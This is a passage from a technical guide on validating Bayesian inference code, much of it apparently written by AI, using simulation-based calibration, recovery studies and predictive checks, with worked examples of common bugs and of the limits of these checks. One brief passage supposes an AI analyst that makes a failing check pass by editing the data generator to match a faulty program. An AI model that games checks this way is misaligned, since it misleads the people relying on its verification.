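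A *Gibbs sampler* draws one parameter at a time from its distribution given the data and the current values of the other parameters. The programmer usually derives these conditional distributions by hand. For the variance of normal measurements, the formula often contains half the sum of squared errors. Code with `scale = b + ss` instead of `scale = b + ss / 2` roughly doubles the estimated variance. A true standard deviation of 2 is then estimated as about 2.8, which a recovery study shows at once. *AI4BayesCode* uses Gibbs updates only as a last resort, because an AI may make hard-to-detect errors in such derivations.

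A second kind of error involves out-of-date values. Suppose a Gibbs sampler has two parameters, a and b:

```
new_a = draw_a(b)
new_b = draw_b(a)      # should be draw_b(new_a)
a, b = new_a, new_b
```

Each new b depends on the previous a, and each new a on the previous b. The program in effect runs two unrelated chains and pairs a value of a from one with a value of b from the other. Each parameter on its own still has the correct distribution, so SBC on a and b separately will pass, but any correlation between them disappears. Ranking the likelihood, or the sum or difference of a and b, exposes the error, as it did when Modrák and colleagues deliberately removed a correlation. With three or more parameters, the individual distributions are generally wrong as well.

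*AI4BayesCode* checks that parameters update in the right order. It also keeps the current values in a shared store, because AI-written code can easily use missing or outdated values when many components have to request them from each other.

Another of its checks looks for parameters that the code never updates. If a parameter stays at its starting value, all its draws are identical, and the true value is either above or below all of them. Every rank is therefore either the lowest or the highest possible. If the sampler updates the parameter but the likelihood formula never uses it, the draws come from the prior and the ranks are uniform. In a recovery plot, both faults produce estimates that don't vary with the true value.

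A *Metropolis sampler* proposes a new value at each step and accepts it with a probability that depends on how plausible it is compared with the current one. If it rejects the proposal, it has to record the current value again. This code doesn't:

```
if accept:
    mu = proposal
    draws.append(mu)   # belongs outside the "if"
```

The sampler rejects proposals most often when it is near the centre of the posterior, where most other values are less plausible. Leaving out the repeated values that should be recorded after rejections therefore removes too many central values. If the proposed steps are very large, the posterior standard deviation comes out 15% too high, and 90% intervals contain the true value 94% of the time. The ranks form a shallow hump, and detecting the error from coverage alone takes about 500 datasets.

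The acceptance probability can also be wrong. To keep a parameter σ positive, a program may propose `sigma * exp(step)`. The acceptance ratio then needs a factor of `proposal / sigma`, because the steps are symmetric on the log scale but not on the original one. Without this factor, the sampler draws from the correct posterior multiplied by 1/σ, as it does when the Jacobian term is missing.

The supplement to *AI4BayesCode* reports tests of complete samplers that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from model descriptions. For the hierarchical model `pilots`, the sampler's 95% intervals contained the true values 44% of the time, compared with 96% for a reference program. Its 20,000 draws typically had an effective sample size of 2 for the worst parameter, so it had barely explored the posterior. The low coverage shows that the output was unreliable, but not that any formula was wrong.

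### Correct models that the sampler cannot explore

A program can state the right model and still give wrong answers because the sampler can't cope with the shape of the posterior. This happened in Talts and colleagues' test of the eight schools model when they wrote it in *centred* form, which draws each school's effect directly from the distribution of effects:

```
theta ~ normal(mu, tau);
```

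Here `theta` holds the eight schools' effects, `mu` is the mean of their distribution, and `tau` sets how much they differ. When `tau` is 5, the effects can vary by several points, but when it is 0.1, they must all lie within a few tenths of `mu`. The posterior is therefore shaped like a funnel, wide at large values of `tau` and very narrow at small ones. A step that suits the wide part is far too long for the narrow part, so the sampler rarely enters the narrow part.

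This is why the draws of `tau` were too large. Talts and colleagues call them too low in the text but too high in the histogram's caption. The caption fits both the ranks and the funnel.

The rewritten version that passed SBC uses the *non-centred* form, which gives each school a standardised effect and calculates the real one from it:

```
theta_tilde ~ normal(0, 1);
theta = mu + tau * theta_tilde;
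```

This is the same model, but the sampler now moves through `theta_tilde`, whose range under the prior doesn't depend on `tau`.

Sampler diagnostics often also reveal the problem. When Xu and colleagues planted a centred model among their test programs, R-hat rose to 1.15 and there were 104 divergent transitions, which are steps where the sampler's numerical approximation broke down. SBC also shows the direction of the error, and it works for samplers that don't produce such warnings, which Talts and colleagues consider its main use for these models.

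An AI analyst that always chose the non-centred form would sometimes make sampling less efficient. The reference results in the *AI4BayesCode* supplement include the effective sample size that Stan achieved with each form. For the eight schools, the typical figure for the worst parameter was 665 with the centred form and 7,593 with the non-centred one, out of 20,000 draws. For a model of radon levels in houses grouped by county, the centred form did better, with 15,161 against 4,591. The centred form usually works well when each group has plenty of data, because the data then determine the group's effect.

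Fast approximations can fail too. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest distribution in which all parameters are independent. This loses the correlations between parameters and usually understates their uncertainty. If two parameters have a normal posterior with a correlation of 0.8, the approximation's standard deviations are only 60% of the correct ones. Its 90% intervals then contain the true value 68% of the time, and the histogram of each parameter's ranks is U-shaped.

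Talts and colleagues tested ADVI, Stan's automatic variational inference, on a linear regression with one slope. SBC showed that ADVI drastically underestimated the slope. Stan's usual sampler produced uniform ranks for the same regression, so the model matched the data generator and the error came from ADVI's approximation.

### Finding the faulty component

A failed check means that the generator, the program and the algorithm don't all agree. According to Modrák and colleagues, developers commonly trust a model and use it to test a new algorithm, while analysts commonly trust an established sampler and use it to test a model. With AI-written code, the tester may have no reason to trust the generator, the program or the algorithm.

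When a check fails, swapping the algorithm is often the simplest first step. Talts and colleagues, for example, fitted the same regression with both ADVI and Stan's sampler. If the failure disappears after the swap, the original algorithm was at fault. If two unrelated algorithms give the same wrong ranks, the tester should look at the model or the generator. Rewriting a hierarchical model in non-centred form is a similar test, because it changes the parameters being sampled but not the model.

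The tester can check the formulas without running a sampler. For a given dataset, the difference in the program's log density between two parameter values should match the difference calculated from a separately written formula. Comparing differences is better than comparing the values themselves because Stan omits constants.

Take the temperature example with `normal(mu, 4)` in place of `normal(mu, 2)`, and measurements that average 1.2. These are the changes in log density when μ goes from 0 to 1:

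| Part of the model | Correct formula | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Likelihood | 4.38 | 1.09 |
| Total | 3.88 | 0.59 |

The priors match, so the error is in the likelihood. The correct change is four times the faulty one, which suggests the program's variance is four times the correct value.

*Alchemize* (2026), a blog post about using language models to translate statistical models into faster programming languages, describes a similar test. The AI revises its translation until the log densities and their gradients (their slopes with respect to each parameter) match those of the original. *AI4BayesCode* lets the AI write gradients by hand for speed, then checks them at several points against automatic differentiation, which calculates gradients directly from the code. Matching an original program shows only that the translation is faithful, since any error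 in the original will be in the translation too.

Another quick test is to run the program without data, in which case the draws should follow the specified prior. A few dozen independent draws are enough to reveal a prior coded as Normal(0, 10) instead of Normal(0, 1), an error that coverage couldn't detect. In the example with the missing Jacobian term, σ would drift towards zero and never settle.

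If these tests don't locate the fault, the tester can simplify the model, as in a recovery study. *Frequently Asked Questions / Frequently Encountered Problems*, a guide for Stan users, suggests replacing a multilevel model with a flat one, or setting parameters that aren't causing trouble to reasonable constants. For SBC, the tester has to make the same change in the generator, or the simplification will itself cause a failure. Starting with a small model is easier still. ALPN Lab warns that errors are much harder to trace when an analyst writes a complex hierarchical model all at once.

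The generator may also be wrong. Morris and colleagues recommend simulating a very large dataset, which can reveal such errors. In the temperature example, the measurements for a fixed μ should have a standard deviation of 2.

An AI analyst told only to make the check pass could change the wrong component. If it put a 4 in the generator to match `normal(mu, 4)`, SBC would pass and the program would still be wrong. The tester has to compare each component with the specification, not just with the other components, to decide which one to correct.

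## Which errors can the checks not expose?

Parameter recovery and SBC both use data simulated from the assumed model, not real data. *What is SBC?* presents this as an advantage, because if the simulated data follow the model's assumptions exactly, any problem must be a bug. But a model can pass both checks and still be wrong about the world. A reply in *SBC doesn't guard against ignoring (some) data/parameters* explains that SBC tests consistency, not correctness, so it can't detect an error if the generator and the program describe the measurements in the same wrong way.

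A *model–data mismatch* occurs when a model is coded correctly but doesn't describe the process that produced the real data. Gelman and colleagues say that a program that fails on data simulated from its own model has no hope of working on real data, but that good inference on simulated data doesn't guarantee good inference on real data.

### Counts that vary too much

Suppose a hospital counts its emergency admissions on 100 days and an AI analyst fits a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Its one parameter, the rate λ, is both the mean and the variance of the counts. The generator simulates Poisson counts, and the program recovers λ without bias. Its 90% intervals contain the true λ 90% of the time, and the ranks are uniform.

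The real counts average 12 a day but have a variance of 36, three times what the model allows, because road accidents and house fires bring in several patients at once. The uncertainty in the average is therefore larger than the program assumes:

standard error under the Poisson model = √(12/100) = 0.35

actual standard error = √(36/100) = 0.60

The program reports a 90% interval of 11.4 to 12.6. Such an interval extends 1.645 Poisson standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is only 0.95 actual standard errors (1.645/√3), so it contains the true mean about 66% of the time. More data doesn't help, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate. The recovery plot and the rank histogram look just as they would if the real counts were Poisson.

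### Comparing the model with the real data

A *posterior predictive check* would reveal this mismatch. The analyst draws a value of λ from the posterior, simulates 100 new daily counts from it, and calculates a statistic such as their variance. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times and sees where the real data's statistic falls among the simulated ones. Here nearly all the simulated variances would be between 7 and 18, but the variance of the real data is 36.

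Xu and colleagues turn this comparison into a number. If u is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, they calculate

p = min(u, 1 − u)

and flag the model if p is below 0.01.

Whether the check exposes a mismatch depends on the statistic. The average of the counts would not reveal one, because the program has fitted λ to that average. Xu and colleagues list statistics that expose particular mismatches, such as the standard deviation for counts that vary too much, the number of zeros for counts with too many zeros, and the maximum for outliers in data modelled as normal. An analyst who doesn't think of the relevant statistic may see no sign of a mismatch.

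Another approach is to leave some of the data out of the fit and calculate their probability under the fitted model, called the *held-out predictive density*. The table compares the Poisson model with a negative binomial, which has a separate parameter for the variance. Both have a mean of 12, and the negative binomial has the correct variance of 36.

| Admissions in a day | Probability under the Poisson | Probability under the negative binomial |
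|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| 24 | 0.08% | 1.0% |

The Poisson model gives higher probabilities than the negative binomial to the counts observed on typical days, and much lower probabilities to those on unusual days. The usual score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, so it falls sharply when a model gives almost no probability to a count that occurs. If the real counts follow this negative binomial, the Poisson model scores 0.43 lower per day on average.

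On average, no model can score higher than the true process. But nobody knows what the true process would score on real data, so a model's score is only useful in comparison with another model's. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues had the correct program to compare against. When there isn't one, they suggest using a simple classical regression or the best of a small library of standard models. A flaw shared by all the models will not show up in the comparison.

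Modrák and colleagues say that reliable inference requires combining SBC with checks of this kind. SBC alone is poor at detecting such mismatches, and it detected only 5% of the faults that Xu and colleagues planted.

### Priors that are wrong in both places

SBC can detect a coded prior that differs from the specification, as the previous section showed. If the specified prior is itself bad, the generator and the program both use it, and the program passes SBC.

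Suppose an AI analyst specifies μ ~ Normal(0, 0.2) for the temperature example, and the 25 measurements average 1.2 degrees. The posterior mean is 0.24, and the 90% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.53. The program has calculated this correctly, but the prior has pulled the estimate most of the way from the measured average to zero.

A *prior predictive check* can reveal the problem before anyone fits the model. The analyst simulates datasets from the prior and asks whether they look plausible to someone who knows the subject. With this prior, about 96% of the simulated averages are between −0.9 and 0.9 degrees. A physicist who has often seen differences of 1 or 2 degrees would object. Bürkner and colleagues describe a version for complicated data, in which the analyst chooses a simple summary of the data, decides which values are plausible, and checks that the simulated values are among them.

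Priors that look harmless one at a time can together imply implausible data. Gelman and colleagues simulated from logistic regressions with 100 observations and a Normal(0, 1) prior on each coefficient. The share of "yes" outcomes varied widely between simulated datasets when the model had two yes/no predictors, but was usually close to 0 or 1 when it had 15. They also mention an air pollution model whose priors produced simulated pollution denser than a black hole.

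The check is limited by the knowledge behind it, and it may miss a prior that gives plausible data for the wrong reasons. In the Galileo example, priors centred on κ = 1.6 and g = 11.2 would give plausible masses of water because only the ratio of the two matters, so someone would have to know that g is not 11.2 to catch the error.

A posterior predictive check is less sensitive to a bad prior, because the model has already been fitted to the data. With the Normal(0, 0.2) prior, about 1.4% of simulated averages would be at least as high as the real average of 1.2, so the model would narrowly pass the check at the 0.01 threshold used by Xu and colleagues.

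### Missing groups and missing variables

The temperature model assumes that all 25 measurements are independent. Suppose the laboratory took five measurements on each of five days and recalibrated the instrument each morning, with an error whose standard deviation across days is 1 degree. Measurements from the same day share that error, so it doesn't average out within the day, and the coverage of the 90% intervals falls to 75%. The checks can't expose this problem if the generator also treats the measurements as independent.

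An analyst who checks the spread of all 25 measurements probably won't notice the error either, because the spread rises only from 2 to about 2.2. The spread of the five daily averages is a better statistic, but with so few days, a test at the 5% level would detect the error only 38% of the time. Many programs also estimate the noise instead of taking it as known, which can make the missing groups even harder to detect. Xu and colleagues point out that a model without groups can widen its predictions enough to cover the variation between groups.

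The same can happen when a regression leaves out a variable. The estimated noise grows to absorb the variable's effect, so the simulated data have the right spread. But the predictions for individual cases are less accurate than they could be, and held-out predictive density exposed the omission in Xu and colleagues' experiments. A plot of the prediction errors against the missing variable would also show it, if someone recorded that variable.

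Leaving out a variable does more harm when it is related to the treatment being studied. Gelman and colleagues simulated a class of students who take a midterm and a final exam, with a treatment in between that adds exactly 10 points to the final score. When weaker students were more likely to receive the treatment, the treated group scored 13.8 points lower on the final, with a standard error of 1.5. A regression that also included the midterm score estimated the effect as 9.7 points.

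A program that only compares the two groups could pass every check on data simulated from its own model, because that model contains no midterm score. It could also pass a posterior predictive check, since the model reproduces the average and spread of final scores in each group. The number −13.8 correctly describes the difference between the groups but is a very poor estimate of the treatment's effect.

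Held-out predictive density would be higher for the better regression here, because midterm scores help predict final scores. But it can also be higher for a worse one. If the treatment works by persuading students to do more homework, adding homework hours to the regression would improve its predictions but make it underestimate the treatment's effect, because the homework coefficient would absorb part of that effect.

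### Models that predict equally well

In some cases no predictive check can distinguish the right model from a wrong one, even with unlimited data. Let x be how much people exercise and y their mood, each measured on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives three explanations for a correlation of 0.8 between them. In the table, z is something unrecorded, such as general health, that affects both.

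| Explanation | Equations | Effect on mood of raising exercise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise improves mood | y = 0.8x + noise with variance 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Good mood leads to exercise | x = 0.8y + noise with variance 0.36 | 0 |
| Health affects both | x = 0.894z + noise with variance 0.2, and the same for y | 0 |

If x, z and the noise are normally distributed, all three explanations produce exactly the same distribution of exercise and mood. Posterior predictive checks and held-out predictive density therefore give the same results for each. Each program would also recover its own coefficients from its own simulated data. Yet the first explanation implies that an exercise programme would improve people's mood, while the other two imply that it would have no effect on mood. Xu and colleagues list this problem among the failures of their method, which relies on predictions.

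Only information from outside the dataset can decide between the three explanations. Sometimes the order of events is enough. A final exam, for example, can't affect a midterm. The most reliable source is an experiment that assigns the treatment at random. When Gelman and colleagues randomized the treatment in their simulated class, the simple difference between the groups was 10.7 points (standard error 1.8), in line with the true effect of 10. Subject knowledge is often less conclusive, as with exercise and mood, where all three explanations are plausible.

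### A correct answer to a different question

An analysis can estimate the wrong *estimand*, the quantity that it was supposed to estimate. Suppose 40% of unvaccinated people and 20% of vaccinated people catch a disease, so the vaccine halves the risk. Logistic regression works with odds (the probability of infection divided by the probability of no infection) and estimates their ratio:

(0.20/0.80) / (0.40/0.60) = 0.375

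An AI analyst that reads the odds ratio of 0.375 as a ratio of risks will report that the vaccine cuts the risk of infection by 62.5% instead of 50%. The checks do not expose this error, because the program recovers the odds ratio accurately, the ranks are uniform, and the model predicts the number of infections correctly.

To find this error, someone has to compare the reported quantity with the original question. It helps to define the answer by what would happen to people. The tester can simulate a large population from the generator with and without the vaccine, count the infections, and compare the reduction with the reported figure. This resembles Sennhenn-Reulen's check on the forestry formula. The simulation works only if the tester knows that the question is about risk.

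### Faults in the data before the fit

Real data usually pass through cleaning, merging and recoding before a program fits a model to them. A tester can run simulated data through the same code, but those data contain only the faults the generator puts into them.

Suppose the temperature sensor writes −99 when it has no reading, and this happens in one of 25 measurements. If the other 24 average 1.2 degrees, the average of all 25 is −2.8, and the program reports a posterior mean of −2.4 with a 95% interval of −3.1 to −1.7. The generator never produces a −99, so checks that use only simulated data don't reveal the error. A posterior predictive check on the smallest measurement would reveal it, because the simulated minimum is almost never below −10.

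Many other faults leave the data looking plausible:

- **Duplicated rows.** A merge may copy every row, so that 25 measurements become 50. The program then reports a posterior standard deviation of 0.272 instead of 0.371, and its 90% intervals have 76% coverage. The average and the range of the measurements are unchanged.
- **Mismatched records.** In a randomised version of the exam study, suppose a merge gives 30% of the students another student's treatment record, chosen at random. The estimated effect falls from 10 points to about 7.
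- **Reversed codes.** If the data file uses 1 for untreated students and the program reads 1 as treated, the estimate becomes −10.

A model fitted to the mismatched or reversed records can reproduce them well. Held-out data won't reveal the fault either, because they come from the same file. If rows are duplicated, the held-out score can even be misleading. A copy of a held-out measurement may remain in the data used for the fit, and a flexible model would score well by memorising it.

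These faults are easier to find in the data than in the fit. An analyst can count the rows before and after each merge, check that every identifier appears once, and trace a few records back to the original forms. A reader who knows the subject may also question an estimate with the wrong sign.

A *sensitivity analysis* repeats an analysis under different reasonable choices, and Bürkner and colleagues include pre-processing choices among those to vary. This shows, for example, whether a conclusion depends on the rule for removing outliers. It won't expose a bad merge if every version uses the merged file.

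### Errors too small or too rare

SBC can in principle detect some errors that a run with too few simulations will miss. The SBC package's tutorial *limits of SBC* gives an example in which the generator draws ten observations from a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, but the program assumes a normal distribution. The two distributions have the same mean and standard deviation, and differ mainly in how often they produce extreme values. The rank plots showed no problem after 10 simulations and looked suspicious for the standard deviation, σ, after 100. Even after 200, the evidence was only somewhat conclusive.

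A more specialised test of the ranks can find some errors with fewer simulations. According to a reply in *SBC's power, false positive, and false discovery rate*, a thread on Stan's user forum, general tests for uniformity often have little power because they check for every kind of deviation at once. A test for one shape, such as a U, has more power to detect that shape but less to detect others.

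The checks can also miss an error that is large but rare. Suppose a program mishandles hospital wards with no admissions, and 0.5% of the simulated datasets contain such a ward. A run of 100 simulations then has a 61% chance of including no such ward. A tester who suspects this kind of error can simulate empty wards directly, rather than relying on the prior to produce them.

### Simulating from a different model

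Simulation can help assess the effects of model–data mismatch if the generator deliberately breaks the model's assumptions. Gelman and colleagues suggest simulating a regression with errors from a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and fitting it with a program that assumes normal errors. SBC will then fail, as it should, and the analyst can use the coverage of the 50% and 95% intervals to judge how bad the inferences are.

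The checks may expose an error in one parameter but not in another. Stan's documentation shows rank histograms for a normal model fitted to data from a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The ranks look uniform for the mean but not for the scale σ, whose estimates are much too high. This is partly because σ is defined differently in the two distributions. The normal model's σ is the standard deviation, which for this Student-t distribution is 1.41 times its scale σ.

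The SBC package's example avoids this problem by rescaling the data so that σ is the standard deviation in both models, but the intervals for σ are still too narrow. A post on Stan's user forum estimates that the 90% interval has between 74% and 85% coverage. With larger datasets the coverage would fall towards 59%, because extreme values make an estimate of σ vary about twice as much as the normal model implies.

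The wrong model is therefore tolerable for an analyst who wants only the mean, but not for one who wants σ, perhaps to set a safety margin. Its intervals for the mean have about the right coverage, although with 4 degrees of freedom and plenty of data a Student-t model would make them about 16% shorter.

Study design also affects how much a mismatch matters. Gelman and colleagues changed their simulated class so that the relation between midterm and final scores was curved, but still fitted a straight line. With random assignment, the estimated effect was 10.5 points, close to the true 10. When weaker students were more likely to receive the treatment, the estimate was 7.3 with a standard error of 0.9, even though the regression included the midterm score.

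Each of these simulations measures only the damage from the departure the tester chose. Suppose a tester simulates temperature measurements with more extreme values than a normal distribution but the same standard deviation of 2. The intervals still cover μ about 90% of the time. But if the real problem is that each measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, perhaps because the instrument drifts, the coverage is 69%, and the tester's simulation does not reveal this.

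Predictive checks can help the analyst choose which departures from the model to simulate. When the hospital's counts have a variance of 36, the analyst can simulate negative binomial counts with that variance, fit the Poisson model to them, and find the 66% coverage. The analyst has to think of a departure independently if it can't be detected in the recorded data, such as an unrecorded cause of both exercise and mood, and guess how strong it might be.

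## Does a pass on simulated datasets hold for the dataset in hand?

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests a program on hundreds of datasets simulated from the prior, and its result is an average over all of them. The analyst has one real dataset, and the program may do much better or worse on it than average.

Suppose a temperature program is correct except when the 25 measurements average more than 2 degrees. It then reports a posterior standard deviation one third of the correct size. Only 3.2% of simulated datasets have an average that high, so overall coverage of the 90% intervals falls only to 88.5%. Detecting that drop at three standard errors would take about 3,400 datasets. But if the real measurements average 2.4 degrees, the 90% interval has only a 42% chance of containing the true difference.

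The reverse can also happen, when a program fails SBC because of datasets that nobody would ever observe. Säilynoja and colleagues give an example from ecology. The Hudson's Bay Company recorded how many hare and lynx pelts it collected each year from 1900 to 1920, and a standard model describes the two populations, H and L, with a pair of equations:

dH/dt = αH − βHL

dL/dt = −γL + δHL

In the model, hares multiply at rate α, lynxes die off at rate γ, and β and δ describe what happens when the two meet. The priors for these four parameters were independent and fairly wide. Many of the histories simulated from them looked nothing like the real one and lacked its regular cycles. Some caused severe convergence problems, and 250 SBC fits took six and a half hours. The ranks of the individual parameters looked fine, but those of the joint likelihood fell outside the 95% band. The sampler worked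 well on the real pelt data, so an analyst who saw only the SBC result might spend days fixing a problem that didn't affect this dataset.

### Keeping only plausible datasets

The best remedy for unrealistic simulated datasets is a better prior, but one can be hard to write down when a model has many predictors. The SBC package's tutorial *rejection sampling* suggests discarding those datasets instead. The generator draws a parameter and a dataset as usual, then draws both again if the dataset fails a plausibility check.

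This doesn't bias the ranks, provided that the test looks only at the data. Let a(y) be the probability of keeping dataset y. The posterior for a dataset that was kept is

p(θ | y, kept) = a(y) p(y | θ) p(θ) / ∫ a(y) p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ = p(θ | y)

because a(y) doesn't depend on θ and cancels. If the test also used the true parameter value, it wouldn't cancel. The tutorial tries both with a model much like the temperature example, in which the prior for μ is Normal(0, 2) and there are ten measurements with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping only datasets whose true μ was above 3 made SBC fail clearly with 200 datasets. Keeping only datasets whose average was above 5 left the ranks uniform over 1,000, even though by calculation fewer than 1% of the simulated datasets qualify.

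Such a filter can also make the test datasets more like the real one. If the tester runs the faulty program above only on datasets that average more than 2 degrees, about ten should be enough to expose the error. Finding those ten would take about 300 simulations, but simulating a dataset usually takes far less computation than fitting a model to it.

The tutorial also allows discarding simulated datasets whose fits produce divergent transitions. But the result then applies only to data that would pass the same filter, which excludes the real dataset if its fit has divergences.

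A post in *Using narrower priors for SBC*, a thread on Stan's user forum, discusses two other options. One is to tolerate a few bad fits, on the grounds that the bias they cause is probably too small to detect with a realistic number of simulations. The other is to run SBC with an unrealistically narrow prior, assuming that a sampler that works with the narrow prior will also work with the wide one. According to the post, this assumption is usually reasonable because many bugs show up under either prior. The tester has to narrow the prior in both the generator and the program, so the run doesn't test the prior used in the real analysis.

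### Posterior SBC

A filter needs someone to decide what counts as similar to the real data, which is easy for an average and hard for a dataset with dozens of relevant features. Säilynoja and colleagues avoid the decision by letting the fitted model choose the parameter values. Their method, *posterior SBC*, works as follows:

1. Fit the program to the real data, y_obs, and keep the posterior draws.
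2. Take one of these draws, θ′, as the true value.
3. Simulate a new dataset, y, from θ′.
4. Fit the program to the real and the new data together.
5. Record the rank of θ′ among the draws from this second posterior.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 and test whether the ranks are uniform.

The justification is the identity behind ordinary SBC, with the posterior in place of the prior:

p(θ′ | y_obs) p(y | θ′) = p(y | y_obs) p(θ′ | y, y_obs)

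Given both datasets, θ′ is a draw from the second posterior, so it should be equally likely to have any rank among the program's draws.

Suppose the real temperature measurements average 1.2, so the posterior has a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The tester draws 0.70 from it and simulates 25 new measurements, which average 0.95. All 50 measurements then average 1.075, and the second posterior has a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.27. About 14% of it lies below 0.70, so the rank of 0.70 among 99 draws would be about 14.

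In the pelt example, fitting the real data took ten seconds. Posterior SBC then ran 500 fits in two and a half hours, each about five times as fast as in ordinary SBC. The ranks of the joint likelihood stayed inside the band. Säilynoja and colleagues conclude that the prior could be improved but does not need to be if the computation already works for the posterior.

Another of their experiments shows a failure that is not visible in the average. They simulated 50 groups of five observations each, with a standard deviation of τ between group means and σ within groups. They wrote the model in both centred and non-centred forms, and ran each check with 500 datasets.

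| Check | Centred form | Non-centred form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SBC | pass | pass |
| Posterior SBC, very different groups (τ = 1.96, σ = 0.06) | pass | fails for τ and the overall mean |
| Posterior SBC, nearly identical groups (τ = 0.06, σ = 1.96) | overestimates τ | pass |

Neither form is right for every dataset, and ordinary SBC would have given an analyst no reason to choose between them. Both test datasets have values of τ and σ that are extreme under the prior. The values 0.06 and 1.96 each cut off about 5% of their prior, so only about one simulated dataset in 400 has both a τ and a σ as extreme as those in either test dataset. Among 500 simulated datasets, one or two such failures are too few to distinguish from random variation.

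Stan's diagnostics were more reliable. On each of the two test datasets, they gave warnings for the form that failed, and 12% of the centred fits in ordinary SBC had divergent transitions. Posterior SBC also showed the direction of the error and that the centred form still gave reasonable estimates of σ.

### What posterior SBC misses

Säilynoja and colleagues assume that the code is correct and test only the sampler. This assumption matters for AI-written programs because posterior SBC takes its true values from the program under test. Suppose the program has the prior Normal(0, 0.2) instead of the specified Normal(0, 1), an error that cut coverage to 29% in an earlier section. Its posterior for the real data is wrong, but posterior SBC uses that posterior as the new prior, and the program updates it correctly with the simulated data. The ranks are uniform for every test quantity, so the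 error passes the check. A missing Jacobian term would also pass, since it has the same effect as a different prior.

Posterior SBC can detect errors in the likelihood if the generator is written separately, but less easily than ordinary SBC. When the real measurements average 1.2, the program with `normal(mu, 4)` reports a standard deviation of 0.49 in the second fit, while its errors have a standard deviation of 0.42. In ordinary SBC the figures were 0.625 and 0.460, which gives a more pronounced hump. It therefore makes sense to run ordinary SBC on the code first, then posterior SBC to check whether the sampler works on the real data.

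The Python package simuk, which offers both kinds of SBC, simulates the new data from the model under test unless the user supplies a separate simulator. An AI analyst that accepts this default would test only the sampler, and might not notice. simuk currently runs posterior SBC only for PyMC models.

The second fit also has twice as much data as the first, which can make the posterior easier to sample. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using only part of the real data for the first fit, so that the combined dataset is closer to the original size. With structured data, the analyst has to decide how to combine the two sets. By default simuk appends the new observations to the old ones, but this isn't always valid, so users can provide their own function. In a study of patients in several hospitals, for instance, the analyst could assign the new patients to the same hospitals or to new ones,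 depending on what the check is meant to test.

Säilynoja and colleagues describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the posterior. The check still averages over a region, though a much smaller one, and it cannot detect a mismatch between the model and the data because the new data are simulated from the fitted model.

### Correcting the intervals

When SBC shows that intervals are too narrow, an analyst might want to widen them rather than find a better algorithm. *Approximate posterior recalibration*, published in March 2026 by Cai, Greengard, Goodrich and Gelman, proposes a way to do this for fast approximations such as variational inference. The procedure starts like SBC, with true values drawn from the prior, but it calculates a correction from the results. For each simulated dataset, the analyst computes how many reported standard deviations the true value lies from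 the posterior mean:

z = (true value − posterior mean) / posterior standard deviation

If the program is calibrated, these z-scores have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is k, the analyst fits the real data and scales the posterior draws around their mean by a factor of k. Alternatively, the analyst can search for the factor that gives intervals at one chosen level, say 90%, the right coverage.

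Cai and colleagues first tried this on a normal model whose posterior they had deliberately made three times too narrow. The correction factor calculated from the z-scores was 3.08, and after correction the 95% intervals had 95.1% coverage. They also tried it on the overall mean in the eight schools model, fitted with ADVI. With 1,000 simulated datasets, the factor was 2.48, and coverage after correction was 95.8% for the 95% intervals and 50.5% for the 50% intervals.

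The second factor accounts for errors in the posteriors' centres as well as their widths. Doubling the width of ADVI's posteriors would have matched the spread of those from Stan's usual sampler, but the intervals would still have had the wrong coverage, because ADVI also misplaced the centres by an amount that varied between datasets. The extra width compensates for these shifts on average, but it doesn't correct the centre of any individual posterior.

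In the temperature program with `normal(mu, 4)`, the z-scores have a standard deviation of 0.74, so recalibration would shrink the posterior standard deviation from 0.625 to 0.460. The 90% intervals would then have exactly 90% coverage over the prior, which would hide the typing error in the program. But the estimate would still be 0.610 times the sample average, and the chance that an interval contains the true value would depend on the data. It would be 96% when the measurements average 0 and 66% when they average 2.4. For measurements that average 1.2, the recalibrated 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 1.63 and still includes zero, unlike the correct one.

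The paper shows that calculating the correction near the real data, by drawing the true values from the posterior instead of the prior, goes wrong even if the computation is exact. For example, with one measurement, y, that has a standard deviation of 1, and a Normal(0, 1) prior, the correct posterior has a mean of y/2 and a standard deviation of 0.71. True values drawn from it centre on y/2, and so do the data simulated from them. Fitting the model to those data pulls the estimates halfway to zero again, to around y/4. The procedure treats this gap as bias, so it shifts the posterior mean to 3y/4 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.61, which makes a correct posterior wrong and overconfident.

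Posterior SBC avoids this problem by including the real data in its second fit, so the posterior replaces the prior in both the simulation and the fit. Cai and colleagues think recalibrating on posterior draws could still work approximately for hierarchical models with many groups, where the data determine the distribution of the group effects and each group serves as another replication.

They also note that the method assumes the model is correct, applies one factor to every dataset, and handles one quantity at a time, so it doesn't produce a corrected joint posterior. For code from an AI analyst, a factor far from 1 is better treated as evidence of a possible bug than as a correction to apply.

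### Networks that return a posterior for any dataset

*Amortized inference* removes most of the computing time spent on refitting. The analyst simulates many pairs of parameters and datasets and uses them to train a neural network to return posterior draws for any dataset it receives. Training is slow, but each later fit typically takes well under a second, so SBC takes seconds instead of hours. Such checks matter more for the network than for a sampler, because the network has no equivalent of R-hat or divergent transitions.

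Ordinary SBC tests the network on datasets drawn from the same distribution as its training datasets, as *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) points out. It therefore shows whether the network has had enough training, but not how the network handles a real dataset unlike any it was trained on.

Säilynoja and colleagues tested this with two models of how people make quick decisions, which combine choices and response times with brain recordings. They trained a network for each model on simulated datasets of 50 to 150 observations. Both networks gave satisfactory results in ordinary SBC, at the size of the real data and at twice that size. In posterior SBC on two real datasets, the first network had minor problems on one dataset and none on the other. The second was badly miscalibrated on both for one parameter, the average time the brain takes to encode what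 the eyes see.

*Coverage is not enough* compared a network with a conventional fit on individual datasets. Both estimated f_NL, a parameter that describes how far the density fluctuations of the early universe departed from a normal distribution. The researchers trained the network on 800 simulated universes with f_NL between −300 and 300, and it passed both SBC and TARP. They then applied the network and the conventional fit, which used an explicit likelihood, to the same 1,000 universes with an f_NL of zero.

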